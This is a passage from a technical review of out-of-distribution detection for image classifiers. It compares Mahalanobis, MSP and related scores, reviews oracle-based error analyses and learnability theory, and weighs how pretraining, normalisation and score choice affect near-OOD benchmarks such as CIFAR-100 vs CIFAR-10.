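where each $A$ is an AUROC on CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10. With 95% for the control, 90% after the removal and 75% from scratch, for example, overlap would account for a quarter of the gain. If the removal left the AUROC within a point of the control's, the objection would have little force for this benchmark.

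Removing the outlier classes from the pretraining data by class name could miss some of their images. Bitterwolf and colleagues found known objects in datasets that were supposed to be free of them, and a street scene filed under another name may well contain a truck, so the removal would have to go by image content as well. The researchers would also have to decide which related classes to remove. If they deleted horses but kept zebras, the network would still learn much of what a horse looks like, but deleting every four-legged animal would also weaken its features for the many mammals in CIFAR-100. Repeating the experiment with progressively wider deletions would show whether the AUROC falls suddenly when the exact classes disappear or gradually as the pretraining data becomes less varied.

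A test that needs less compute would leave the pretraining alone and use outliers that ImageNet-21k lacks. Hendrycks and colleagues prepared a second version of Species for a similar purpose, but they report no results for it. It divides the images by individual species, so that a researcher can fine-tune a network to name some species and measure how well it rejects the rest. Running this test with the Mahalanobis score, on both a pretrained network and one trained from scratch, would show whether pretraining helps a classifier reject species that were absent from both pretraining and fine-tuning. The images would first need the kind of checking that NINCO received, since some of the unfamiliar mushrooms might otherwise count as familiar ones.

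## The view that detectors built on classifiers answer the wrong question

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025), an extended version of an ICML paper, argues that the scores used for detection measure the wrong thing. A detector should estimate whether an input comes from a different distribution than the training images. The Mahalanobis score instead measures how far an embedding lies from the training embeddings, and MSP measures how sure the classifier is about which known label to choose. Li and colleagues hold that neither a better-designed score nor a larger network closes the gap between these quantities and the one a detector should estimate. Their objection would stand even if removing the overlapping classes from ImageNet-21k hardly changed the ViT's AUROC, a result that would answer Hendrycks and colleagues.

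### Why a classifier can miss an obvious outlier

Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks), which it classified with 95% accuracy. When they used the Mahalanobis score to reject dogs, the AUROC was 53.7%, barely better than guessing. In a plot of the embeddings, the dogs overlap almost entirely with the cats. Fur and legs are enough to tell a cat from an airplane or a truck, and dogs have both, so training did not require the network to learn how a dog differs from a cat.

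MSP can fail in the same way. A small network trained only on automobiles and trucks labelled dogs as trucks about as confidently as it labelled real trucks. Winkens and colleagues had made a similar point with their toy network, which lost the axis it didn't need to tell its two classes apart, and they responded by training networks that keep more information. Li and colleagues doubt that any such fix would work in general, because the information a detector needs depends on the outlier.

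Another problem with confidence is that a classifier can be unsure about a familiar image. Many ImageNet photographs contain several of the 1,000 known objects. Given a picture of a desk with a laptop and a mug, a classifier might split the probability between labels and produce a low MSP, although nothing in the picture is new. Li and colleagues used human annotations to find such images and tried to separate them from ImageNet-OOD, a set of images from ImageNet-21k classes outside the 1,000, but the AUROC was only about 60%. The classifiers made the opposite error on pictures of stripes from a texture dataset, where they were as confident as on ID images. Across 14 networks and three outlier datasets, MSP accepted 66.5% of the outliers on average when the threshold accepted 95% of ID images.

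They report a similar failure in a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. At the same threshold, it accepted about 95% of the sentence pairs in a dataset built from image captions. This is weaker evidence because that dataset uses the same three labels as the training data, and the usual definition of out-of-distribution data requires new classes. Under that definition, the model was right to accept the pairs.

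### Dividing the error with an oracle

To measure the effect of these failures, Li and colleagues trained an oracle, a linear classifier trained to tell the embeddings of ID and OOD images apart, and tested it on held-out images. A real detector has no access to the outliers, so they treat the oracle's AUROC as a ceiling for any score computed from the same embeddings. They attribute the oracle's errors to "indistinguishable features", meaning that the network's embeddings don't capture the difference between the ID and OOD images.

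The other source of error is "irrelevant features". An embedding has hundreds of dimensions, and perhaps only a few of them distinguish a particular kind of outlier. The Mahalanobis score adds up deviations in all of them, so the useful ones can drown. To estimate this cost, Li and colleagues applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, to the ID and OOD embeddings together. They kept the top 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, whichever gave the Mahalanobis score its best AUROC. With $A$ for AUROC, the total error then divides as follows:

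$$1-A_{\text{Maha}}=\underbrace{(1-A_{\text{oracle}})}_{\text{indistinguishable}}+\underbrace{(A_{\text{selected}}-A_{\text{Maha}})}_{\text{irrelevant}}+\underbrace{(A_{\text{oracle}}-A_{\text{selected}})}_{\text{other}}$$

If, for example, the Mahalanobis score reached 75%, the version with selected directions 86% and the oracle 90%, indistinguishable features would account for 10 percentage points of the error, irrelevant features for 11 and other causes for 4.

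Li and colleagues tested this on two ResNets and two Vision Transformers trained on ImageNet. Selecting directions raised the Mahalanobis AUROC by more than ten points on average. For the ViTs, it closed nearly the whole gap to the oracle, so their embeddings held much more of the relevant information than the Mahalanobis distance captured.

The experiments give little reason to expect that a better score could find the right directions without seeing any outliers. For the smaller ViT, using the 32 directions chosen with ImageNet-OOD raised the AUROC on ImageNet-OOD but lowered it on textures and iNaturalist photographs. This is also evidence against the simpler explanation that discarding minor directions helps with every kind of outlier. The relative Mahalanobis score and ViM, two more elaborate scores that try to discount irrelevant directions using ID data alone, improved the ViTs' results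 on ImageNet-OOD little or not at all.

### Larger networks and other remedies

The scaling test covers twelve networks, from a ResNet-18 to ViT-G/14, a very large Vision Transformer pretrained with DINOv2, which learns from internet-scale image collections without labels. On ImageNet vs ImageNet-OOD, the error from indistinguishable features shrank slowly as the networks grew and was still over 5% for the largest, even though the oracle had trained on the same kind of outliers. If the oracle's scores for ID images and outliers follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 95% means accepting about a quarter of the outliers at a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images.

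At every size, the best of six real scores stayed below the oracle, and using the outliers to select directions recovered much of the difference. Scale did help, though. MSP accepted 83.2% of ImageNet-OOD images with the ResNet-18 and 56.2% with ViT-G/14, and the rates for three other scores computed from the logits fell from about 85% to between 45% and 47%. The later *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) takes its outliers from ImageNet's own validation set. Its best supervised classifier, built on an even larger backbone (the 7-billion-parameter DINOv3), still accepts 64.4% of them.

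Li and colleagues go on to reject the other common remedies, mostly with small experiments:

- **Outlier exposure.** A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with a set of known outliers got better at rejecting most kinds of new class, but not handwritten digits, which look nothing like the training outliers. Its accuracy on altered pictures of the known classes, such as blurred or noisy ones, fell by more than 10%. The few-shot method of Fort and colleagues should avoid that loss, because it leaves the original network unchanged, but it depends just as much on which outliers the team has collected.
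- **An extra class for "anything else".** Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. It rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups. It could not reliably reject hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.
- **Ensembles.** These train several networks and treat their disagreement as a sign of novelty. With unlimited ID data the networks would all agree, yet outliers would still exist, so disagreement can't be the same thing as being OOD. In a test with three known classes and an approximate distribution over the final layer's weights, detection got worse as the training data grew.

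The argument about ensembles concerns a limit that no real dataset reaches. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) agrees with the critique that how researchers construct the outliers shapes the task, but it still uses epistemic uncertainty to detect outliers with a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. Mutual information, the standard measure, did best of the three measures compared.

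Generative models look more promising, because they estimate directly how probable an image is under the training distribution. But a low probability is not the same as a high chance of being OOD. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{OOD}\mid x)\propto\frac{p(x\mid \text{OOD})}{p(x)}$$

and a model of the training data gives no information about the numerator. Li and colleagues illustrate this with single numbers. ID values follow a bell curve centred on 0, and outliers follow one centred on 2, both with standard deviation 1. A perfect model of the ID data treats −1.5 as more suspicious than 0.5, although an outlier is far more likely to be 0.5. Its AUROC works out at 85.5%. A badly wrong model centred far to the left simply ranks larger numbers as more unusual, and it reaches 92.1%, the best possible. Something similar happened with real embeddings. When Li and colleagues made the bell-shaped clouds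 behind the Mahalanobis score fit the ImageNet embeddings less well, by moving the covariance towards the identity matrix, detection of ImageNet-OOD steadily improved.

The likelihood ratio that Ren and colleagues used on bacterial DNA can be read as a partial answer, since their background model roughly estimates the numerator. But the ratio helped because they knew which distracting signal the background model had to cancel.

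### How much weight the oracle can bear

The paper's strongest claim, that no feature-based method can detect the outliers the oracle misses, doesn't follow, because the oracle is linear and can separate embeddings only with a flat boundary. Suppose that along some direction the ID embeddings cluster near 0, while half of the outliers lie near −5 and half near +5. Any linear score along that direction ranks half of the outliers as very unusual and the other half as very familiar. Its AUROC is 50%, so the method would give an irreducible error of 50%, even though the distance from 0 detects almost every outlier. The Mahalanobis score is a distance of this kind, so in principle it could beat the oracle.

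In the scaling experiments it never did, and neither did any of the other five scores. Embeddings also have hundreds of dimensions, where a flat boundary is often enough. The flaw may therefore matter little in practice, but the "over 5%" is an upper estimate of the error that the largest network's embedding forces on a detector, and a more flexible oracle could only lower it. *MOOD* (2026), a benchmark for models that predict the properties of materials, trained both a linear classifier and a small neural network and found almost no difference between their average AUROCs (54.3% and 54.2%). Both are so near chance that the comparison is weak evidence about images.

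Two other things could inflate the estimate. The oracle uses only the embedding just before the final layer, and earlier layers may keep details that this embedding lacks. Lee and colleagues' full Mahalanobis detector combined several layers. Any outlier photograph that includes a known object would also count as indistinguishable, though that would be a flaw in the dataset.

The scaling result also doesn't test the explanation illustrated by the dog experiment, that a classifier drops whatever its labels don't require, because DINOv2 learns without class labels. Its gaps show that a very large network's features are incomplete for this test, a more ordinary limitation that shrinks with scale.

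For CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10, Fort and colleagues had in effect already trained an oracle. Their few-shot classifier, trained on the fixed embeddings of the fine-tuned network with a hundred images of each outlier class, reached 99.67%, compared with 96.23% for the Mahalanobis score. The embeddings therefore account for at most a third of a point of the Mahalanobis score's error. About nine tenths of that error arises because the score is computed without examples of the outliers. On this pair, Li and colleagues' complaint that scores use the features badly explains most of the error, and their complaint about missing features explains little of it.

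Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, found the same pattern more widely and describes the result as complementary to theirs. Balachandran measured how a transformer's embedding changes when parts of its attention are switched off, in 19 settings covering seven datasets. A linear classifier with access to the outliers separated them with AUROCs between 87% and 100%, and no detector fitted on ID data alone matched it. In a separate check of 24 standard benchmark pairs on networks pretrained on ImageNet, only CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 combined near-perfect separation by the supervised classifier with an AUROC below 65% for every ordinary detector.

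Balachandran also warns that some failures have a much simpler cause. On a benchmark of scanned documents, one detector scored 32.6%, far below chance, because the network had trained on the "outlier" class. After Balachandran deleted that class from the training data and retrained the network, the detector scored 91.1% on it.

The 96% is still a real result. A score that measures the wrong quantity can be useful if it usually tracks the right one, and how often it does depends on the network and the outliers. The three-class experiment is close to the worst case, since the network had almost nothing to learn and the outlier was the nearest neighbour of a known class. A network that has learned 21,000 classes has had to separate dogs from cats, and different kinds of dog from each other. Li and colleagues acknowledge that pretraining over many classes "can be a useful intervention" and generally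 improves detection.

They also tested 54 networks with nine architectures and six kinds of pretraining. Among the weaker networks, AUROC rose almost linearly with ImageNet accuracy. Above roughly 75% accuracy, the pretraining data made more difference, and networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k jumped ahead on ImageNet-OOD with hardly any gain in accuracy. Li and colleagues attribute the jump to class overlap, because ImageNet-OOD's images come from ImageNet-21k. They therefore rely partly on Hendrycks and colleagues' objection to explain the best results.

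### What learning theory proves

Li and colleagues say that OOD detection isn't inherently difficult, since a dog is plainly different from a truck. Learning theory gives a less comfortable answer. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked when any algorithm, built on a classifier or not, can be guaranteed to succeed. The algorithm sees only labelled ID data. It must work for every pair of ID and OOD distributions in some specified family, and its error must approach the lowest achievable error as the data grow. If a share $\alpha$ of the test inputs are outliers, the error of a classifier $h$ is

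$$R^{\alpha}(h)=(1-\alpha)\,R^{\text{in}}(h)+\alpha\,R^{\text{out}}(h)$$

where $R^{\text{in}}$ is its error on ID inputs and $R^{\text{out}}$ its error on outliers. Fang and colleagues proved that detection is learnable only if, for every value of $\alpha$,

$$\inf_h R^{\alpha}(h)=(1-\alpha)\inf_h R^{\text{in}}(h)+\alpha\inf_h R^{\text{out}}(h)$$

Here $\inf_h$ means the lowest error any available classifier can reach. The condition requires that a single classifier can do about as well on each group as the best classifier for that group.

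The condition fails when the ID and outlier distributions overlap. Suppose inputs are single numbers, with ID inputs spread evenly from 0 to 2 and outliers from 1 to 3. Accepting everything makes no errors on ID inputs, and rejecting everything makes none on outliers, so the condition requires a single rule that makes no errors on either. No such rule exists, because half of each group lies between 1 and 2. When the groups are equally common, the best rule is wrong a quarter of the time. The best rule for inputs between 1 and 2 also depends on how common outliers are, which can't be learned from ID data.

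Near-OOD datasets may well overlap like this. The CIFAR pair does in places, such as the fox that CIFAR-10 labels as a cat. Fang and colleagues conclude that near-OOD detection may not be learnable and leave its feasibility as an open question.

Detection may not be learnable even when the ID and outlier distributions don't overlap. Any finite training sample leaves gaps, and a learner can't tell from the sample alone whether a gap contains more ID inputs or outliers. For fully connected neural networks, Fang and colleagues proved that detection across all non-overlapping pairs of ID and outlier distributions is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are about $10^{7398}$ possible colour images of CIFAR's size, so a guarantee that applies as the training data grow without limit has little practical use.

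The positive results need stronger assumptions. If every outlier lies at least some minimum distance from every ID input, detection is learnable under mild further conditions, which is consistent with the good results on far-OOD tests. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extended the theory to AUROC. AUROC doesn't depend on how common outliers are, but similar impossibility results hold for it.

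Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, relaxed the requirement for learnability by letting the amount of data needed differ from one distribution to another. This turned several negative results positive. For example, if ID and OOD inputs are separated by a known minimum distance $\tau$, an algorithm can accept only inputs within $\tau$ of a training example. It never accepts an outlier, and it wrongly rejects fewer ID inputs as the training set grows. Sufficiently smooth distributions are learnable even without a minimum distance. Non-overlap between the ID and OOD distributions is still not enough on its own, which disproved a conjecture by Fang and colleagues.

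These theorems cover algorithms that learn only from ID data, so they don't directly apply to a network pretrained on ImageNet-21k. They do apply to a detector fitted on top of such a network, if the embeddings are treated as its inputs. Garov and Chaudhuri note that a suitably trained network may create the required separation in its embeddings. Fort and colleagues' plots of the fine-tuned ViT seem to show an example of this.

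The theory is also awkward for the alternative that Li and colleagues recommend, detectors that try to estimate directly how likely an input is to be OOD. Such an estimate needs an assumption about what the outliers are like, and ID data can't supply one. Fang and colleagues concluded that no single algorithm should be expected to work everywhere, and that different settings will need different detectors.

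## How much the choice of detection score still matters on pretrained models

The choice of detection score still matters on pretrained networks. In Fort and colleagues' figures for CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10, MSP does not match the best score. The table gives each network's shortfall from a perfect AUROC, in percentage points.

| Network | Shortfall with MSP | Shortfall with Mahalanobis score | Share removed |
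|---|---|---|---|
| BiT R50x1 | 18.9 | 18.3 | 3% |
| BiT R101x3 | 16.3 | 9.9 | 39% |
| MLP-Mixer | 9.8 | 4.7 | 52% |
| ViT-B/16 | 8.1 | 4.5 | 45% |
| ResNet-ViT hybrid | 7.9 | 3.8 | 52% |

Replacing MSP with the Mahalanobis score removes about half of the shortfall on the hybrid but changes almost nothing on BiT R50x1. The Mahalanobis score dates from 2018, and on the networks of that time it was hardly better than MSP on this pair. It became useful for near-OOD detection only with embeddings from better networks.

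In the same figures, going from BiT R50x1 with MSP to the hybrid with the Mahalanobis score removes 15.1 points of shortfall. Changing the network first removes 10.9 points, and then changing the score removes another 4.2. In the reverse order, the score removes 0.6 points and the network 14.5. By this rough comparison, the network accounts for 72% to 96% of the improvement, depending on the order.

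The pattern reverses when CIFAR-10 is the ID dataset. There the Mahalanobis score cuts BiT R50x1's shortfall from 14.1 points to 4.5, but the hybrid's only from 2.3 to 1.5. So the old score doesn't always work better on the newer designs.

### Relative Mahalanobis distance

The Mahalanobis score adds up an embedding's deviations in every direction, including directions that have nothing to do with novelty. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, proposed subtracting a background distance. They fit one extra bell-shaped cloud to all the training embeddings together, ignoring the class labels. Let $D_c(x)$ be the squared Mahalanobis distance to class $c$, and $D_0(x)$ the squared distance to the centre of the background cloud, measured with that cloud's own covariance. The relative Mahalanobis score is

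$$M_{\text{rel}}(x)=\max_c\,\big[D_0(x)-D_c(x)\big]$$

An image scores high when it fits one class much better than it fits the training data in general. Ren and other colleagues had used the same idea on bacterial DNA, where a background model cancelled the effect of the sequences' general letter composition.

Ren and colleagues illustrated the effect of the subtraction with simulated inputs of 1,024 numbers each. Two known classes differ only in the first number, which centres on −1 for one class and 1 for the other, with a standard deviation of 0.25. Outliers have a first number near −3 or 3. The other 1,023 numbers follow the same distribution for every input.

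An outlier's first number is eight standard deviations from the nearest class mean, which adds about 64 to its squared distance. The remaining numbers add about 1,023 to every input's squared distance, with a standard deviation of about 45. This random variation often hides the outlier's extra 64, so the Mahalanobis AUROC was only 83%. The background distance contains the same 1,023 random terms, so subtracting it removes them, and the relative score separated the two groups perfectly.

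Ren and colleagues found something similar in real embeddings. They trained a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100 from scratch and split the Mahalanobis distance into contributions from each direction in which its embeddings vary. In the 120 directions with the most variation, CIFAR-10 images lay clearly farther from the class means than CIFAR-100 images did. The two groups looked alike in the remaining directions, which made up a large part of the total distance. Subtracting the background distance reduced the contribution from these remaining directions almost to zero.

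The table shows AUROC in per cent. The CLINC benchmark tests whether a classifier of users' requests can spot requests that fit none of its categories. Networks without fine-tuning have no MSP score because they have no classifier for the known classes.

| Network | Test | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, from scratch | CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 | 74.9 | 81.0 | 80.1 |
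| ViT-B/16, pretrained only | CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 | 67.2 | 79.9 | – |
| CLIP, pretrained only | CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 | 71.4 | 81.8 | – |
| BiT R50x1, fine-tuned | CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 | 81.4 | 84.6 | 81.0 |
| ViT-B/16, fine-tuned | CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 | 94.4 | 93.1 | 92.3 |
| BERT, pretrained only | CLINC | 75.5 | 92.0 | – |
| BERT, fine-tuned | CLINC | 97.9 | 97.6 | 97.0 |

The correction helps most on networks without fine-tuning. Fine-tuning raised the ViT's plain Mahalanobis AUROC by 27 points, to slightly above that of the relative score. Ren and colleagues conjecture that fine-tuning removes most of the directions that the known classes and the outliers share, which leaves little to subtract. They report the same Mahalanobis and relative figures for BiT with and without fine-tuning, so one pair is probably a copying error. The 81.4% is at least close to the 81.7% that Fort and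 colleagues measured after fine-tuning.

On the DNA benchmark, how much pretraining appears to help depends on the detection score. At the end of fine-tuning, the pretrained transformer had an AUROC of 55.9% with the plain Mahalanobis score and 72.0% with both MSP and the relative score. With the plain score, AUROC peaked at 77.49% early in fine-tuning, when the transformer classified only 84.0% of test sequences correctly, and then fell as accuracy improved.

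That peak matches, to two decimals, the DNA result that Fort and colleagues published. They list it beside an accuracy of 89.84%, which Ren and colleagues report for the end of fine-tuning. The two papers share three authors, so the published figures seem to combine two stages of training. After training finished, the transformer led the convolutional network by 3 points with the relative score and 5.5 with MSP, compared with almost 13 in Fort and colleagues' table. This makes the DNA benchmark weaker evidence that pretraining helps with classes absent from the pretraining data.

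### How the type of pretraining decides which score works

Müller and Hein (2024) tested 296 ViTs on the same task in *How to Train Your ViT for OOD Detection* to find out which parts of the training matter. All were classifiers for the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Of these, 222 came from a public collection of ViTs trained with labels on either the 1,000-class ImageNet or ImageNet-21k. Their training recipes varied in data augmentation, weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training). The last stage, fine-tuning on ImageNet, used one of two learning rates, which set the size of each training step. The other 74 networks had started as CLIP and differed only in their fine-tuning.

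Müller and Hein used photographs from NINCO, a hand-checked collection, as outliers. They also used synthetic images, such as noise and plain colours, that any detector ought to reject. Their FPR95 is the share of outliers that a detector accepts.

The best score depended on the pretraining:

- **ImageNet-21k.** The Mahalanobis score gave the best results in the study, with an FPR95 below 30% on NINCO for the best networks. MaxLogit gave roughly 45% to 60%.
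- **ImageNet only.** The Mahalanobis score still beat MaxLogit on NINCO, and the relative version was slightly better again.
- **CLIP.** MaxLogit was the best choice. Scores computed from the embeddings, including Mahalanobis, often accepted more than 90% of outliers.

Müller and Hein suspect that CLIP's poor results come from its training, which compares only the directions of embeddings and so may arrange them in a way that doesn't suit the Mahalanobis score.

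Small differences in fine-tuning also affected detection. When a ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21k was fine-tuned at a learning rate of 0.01, the Mahalanobis score usually rejected nearly all the synthetic images. At 0.03, it always accepted at least 30% of them, and often many more. Classification accuracy did not predict this failure, since some of the networks affected were among the most accurate in the study. A detector could therefore do well on difficult photographs and still accept images of noise.

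Fine-tuning was also necessary. Before fine-tuning, the best ImageNet-21k networks had an FPR95 of about 40% on NINCO with the Mahalanobis score, and they accepted 40% to 90% of the synthetic images as in-distribution. Müller and Hein recommend heavier weight decay in pretraining and a small learning rate in fine-tuning. They identified this recipe by comparing results on the outliers, so it may not work for other kinds of network.

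### Normalising the embeddings

Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, traced much of this inconsistency to the length of the embeddings, the square root of the sum of their squared entries. If each class formed a bell-shaped cloud, as the Mahalanobis score assumes, its embeddings would all have nearly the same length in about a thousand dimensions, because their random deviations in so many directions average out. The squared length would stay close to

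$$\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)+\lVert\mu_c\rVert^2$$

where $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)$ is the total variance over all directions. Müller and Hein checked this on Swin V2, a transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k. The lengths varied much more than the assumption allows, both within classes and between them.

Sharing one variance across classes hurts detection when some classes scatter more than others. Suppose that class A's embeddings have a length of about 10 and scatter sideways with a standard deviation of 1, while class B's have a length of about 2 and scatter with a standard deviation of 0.2. If the classes are equally common, the shared variance is the average of 1 and 0.04, which is 0.52. An outlier 1 unit to the side of class B's mean is five of B's standard deviations away, yet its squared distance is only 1/0.52, or 1.9. An ordinary image from class A that lies 2 units to the side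 of A's mean has a squared distance of 4/0.52, or 7.7, so it is scored as more anomalous than the outlier.

Müller and Hein's remedy is to divide every embedding by its length before computing the class means, the covariance and the score:

$$\hat f(x)=\frac{f(x)}{\lVert f(x)\rVert_2}$$

In the example, both classes then have a scatter of about 0.1. The outlier's squared distance rises to about 20 and the ordinary image's falls to about 4.

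The real networks behaved much like the example. On Swin V2, images with short embeddings got small Mahalanobis distances whether they were ID or OOD, so the score accepted many outliers as ID. This also explains the failures on synthetic images. A plain black image causes little activity in a network, so its embedding is short. On Swin V2, normalisation reduced the number of failed synthetic tests, those where the score accepted at least 10% of the outliers, from 10 of 17 to none. On NINCO, it cut FPR95, the share of outliers accepted, from 58.2% to 31.3%.

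Over 44 ImageNet classifiers and five outlier datasets, normalisation cut the Mahalanobis score's average FPR95 from 42.5% to 34.9%, while MSP averaged 52.7%. It helped 41 of the 44 classifiers, and two of the three exceptions were ViTs from the 2024 study's collection, whose embeddings already had nearly constant lengths. Normalisation also fixed much of the problem with CLIP. On a CLIP-pretrained ViT-B/16 with further training on labelled images, the plain Mahalanobis score had an FPR95 of 43.2%, slightly worse than MSP's 42.2%, and the normalised score had 28.1%.

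### The score and the pretraining compared

Müller and Hein's 44 networks include five medium-sized designs (ConvNeXt, ConvNeXt V2, Swin V2, DeiT3 and ViT), each with and without ImageNet-21k pretraining. This allows a fairer comparison between score and backbone, because the design stays the same. The table gives the average FPR95 of the five, which is the percentage of outliers accepted.

| Training | MSP | Mahalanobis | Normalised Mahalanobis |
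|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet only | 61.3 | 49.9 | 43.4 |
| ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 44.8 | 33.1 | 26.6 |

Adding ImageNet-21k pretraining while keeping MSP removes 16.5 points, and replacing MSP with the normalised Mahalanobis score while keeping the smaller training set removes 17.9. In this comparison, the better score helped about as much as pretraining on some 20,000 extra classes. The two changes together remove 34.8 points, almost exactly the sum, so neither makes the other redundant.

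The result depends on how good the smaller training set already is. Networks trained only on ImageNet have still seen more than a million photographs, so the comparison is between a large training set and a larger one. Class overlap may also explain part of the gain from pretraining. Müller and Hein point out that most of the five outlier datasets contain some images of known classes.

The gap between small ResNets and pretrained networks is much wider on CIFAR-100. Müller and Hein compared the two types of network on this dataset, averaging FPR95 over six outlier datasets, one of them CIFAR-10. Changing from MSP to the normalised Mahalanobis score cut the share of outliers accepted from 80.6% to 72.9% for a ResNet-18, and from 52.2% to 18.6% for a small ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21k. Replacing the ResNet with the ViT lowered the share by 28 points with MSP and by 54 with the Mahalanobis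 score. The choice of score mattered more on the pretrained network, as it had in Fort and colleagues' CIFAR-100 results.

### Detectors that use only class names

CLIP can also work as a detector without fine-tuning, by scoring images against the names of the known classes. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a score that performs best on one dataset or network also performs best on others. It compared seven scores with CLIP on 17 ID datasets, ranging from ImageNet to satellite images and line drawings, then compared five of them on SigLIP 2 and PE-Core, two newer networks of the same type.

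The table shows FPR95, the percentage of outliers accepted, for five of the scores on CLIP. MCM applies a softmax to the similarities and takes the top value. Energy combines all the similarities into one total. NegLabel also compares the image with thousands of words from the WordNet database that are unrelated to the known classes.

| Known classes | MCM | MaxLogit | Energy | Mahalanobis | NegLabel |
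|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 61 | 75 | 97 | 96 | 47 |
| Bird species (CUB-200) | 23 | 2 | 21 | 2 | 2 |
| Satellite images (EuroSAT) | 98 | 61 | 22 | 0 | 38 |
| Line drawings (Quickdraw) | 97 | 40 | 16 | 0 | 45 |
| CIFAR-100 | 83 | 65 | 78 | 39 | 89 |
| Average of 16 datasets | 56 | 51 | 68 | 35 | 36 |

Each of the seven scores accepted more than 80% of the outliers on at least one dataset. Mahalanobis had the best average across datasets but one of the worst results on ImageNet, the dataset researchers most often use to compare these scores.

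De la Jara and colleagues explain the reversals by two properties of an image's similarities to the class names. The level is the highest similarity. The sharpness is how far the highest similarity stands above the average one. If $\ell_c$ is the similarity to class name $c$, $K$ the number of names and $T$ a large softmax temperature, then MCM is approximately

$$\frac{1}{K}+\frac{1}{KT}\Big(\max_c \ell_c-\operatorname{mean}_c \ell_c\Big)$$

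so it depends only on sharpness, whereas MaxLogit uses only the level. The birds in CUB-200 differ from the outliers mainly in level, which is why MaxLogit did so much better than MCM there. On ImageNet, with its thousand names, sharpness was the better guide. Satellite images match none of their class names sharply, because CLIP learned mostly from captioned photographs, so MCM had almost nothing to go on.

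NegLabel also depends on its extra words. Its selection procedure picked nearly the same words for every dataset, with about 90% matching those it chose for ImageNet. Compared with MCM, these words improved detection by 13 points on ImageNet but worsened it on CIFAR-100 and on handwritten digits, where the loss was 38 points.

Changing only the network can also change which score is best. De la Jara and colleagues grouped their datasets into 13 units and compared the five scores that need only the class names. The best score differed among the three networks in seven of the units. The comparison left out Mahalanobis, so it doesn't show how well that score's ranking would carry over between networks.

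Much of this evidence comes from easy outliers. For most of the datasets, the outliers came from one shared pool of ImageNet-style photographs, so the satellite row tests whether a score can separate satellite images from ordinary photographs. The researchers also left in outliers that might belong to a known class. The reversals are therefore good evidence that rankings don't transfer, but weaker evidence about near-OOD detection.

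De la Jara and colleagues' remedy is to combine a score with level and sharpness, and to reject an image if any of the three is unusual for ID images. On the five tasks they used to develop it, the method cut MCM's average FPR95 from 42.6% to 30.5% and narrowed the gap between the best and worst of five scores from 30 points to 3. When they applied it unchanged to SigLIP 2 and PE-Core, it lowered average FPR95 on both but worsened 5 of the 15 individual results (five tasks on each of the three networks), including both ImageNet tasks on SigLIP 2.

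### Scores carried over better than training procedures

Methods like MSP and the Mahalanobis score work on a finished network, so they could be applied to ViTs as soon as ViTs existed, and researchers are still developing new ones. In *Sparsity as a Key*, Oh, Shin and Kim (2026) left a pretrained ViT-B/16 unchanged and trained a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network, on its embeddings. The autoencoder rewrites each embedding as a long list of features, of which only a fixed number can be active at once. Oh and colleagues found that each ImageNet class has its own set of strongly active features, with almost no overlap between classes. An outlier activates the features of the class it most resembles, but more weakly and with a flatter pattern, so the score measures how far an image departs from that class's usual pattern. They call the score's FPR95 strong and its AUROC competitive.

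Detection methods that change the training are harder to use with large pretrained models. Few teams can repeat the pretraining of a large network with a different objective, and Müller and Hein note that some of the training data may not be public. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) write in *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* that changing the training can also lower accuracy on the known classes.

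Contrastive training, which Winkens and colleagues used on CIFAR, is similar to the way CLIP learns from captioned images. Earlier detectors that train with contrastive losses, such as SSD+ and CIDER, normalised embeddings before scoring them because their training did the same. Müller and Hein showed that normalising also helps networks trained without it. In their tests on an ImageNet ResNet-50 trained with a contrastive loss, normalising cut the share of outliers accepted by the Mahalanobis score from 95.5% to 44.5%.

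Small networks are still regularly used as test beds. Lee, Yang and colleagues, for example, report results for a WideResNet-40-2 trained on CIFAR-100 alongside larger networks. Their score needs no special training. It keeps running averages of the embeddings that look ID and of those that look OOD, so it can adapt to changes such as fog or sensor noise. On ImageNet pictures with heavy artificial distortions, they found that scores relying on statistics from the training images fell to an AUROC of around 50%. The Mahalanobis score relies on such statistics, so its advantage on clean benchmarks may not hold when the camera or the weather changes.

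*Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) also applies a new score to a small network, a ResNet-18. Adjusting the covariance for each test image raised the Mahalanobis score's average AUROC over four near-OOD tests from 68.8% to 79.8%.

Researchers also still work on specialised training. Genç and colleagues compared training objectives for OOD detection in 2026. *Towards Robust Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes a self-supervised detector, partly because relative Mahalanobis rests on statistical assumptions that often fail on other datasets. Müller and Hein's measurements support this criticism, but their fix required no retraining.

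### Where no suitable pretraining set exists

Special training is most justified in fields where large general datasets help little. Pretraining on web images did not help the Plex networks classify retina scans, and pretraining added only a few points for fully trained networks on the bacterial DNA benchmark. The choice of detection score mattered more on that benchmark, where replacing the plain Mahalanobis score with the relative one added 16 points for both the convolutional network and the transformer.

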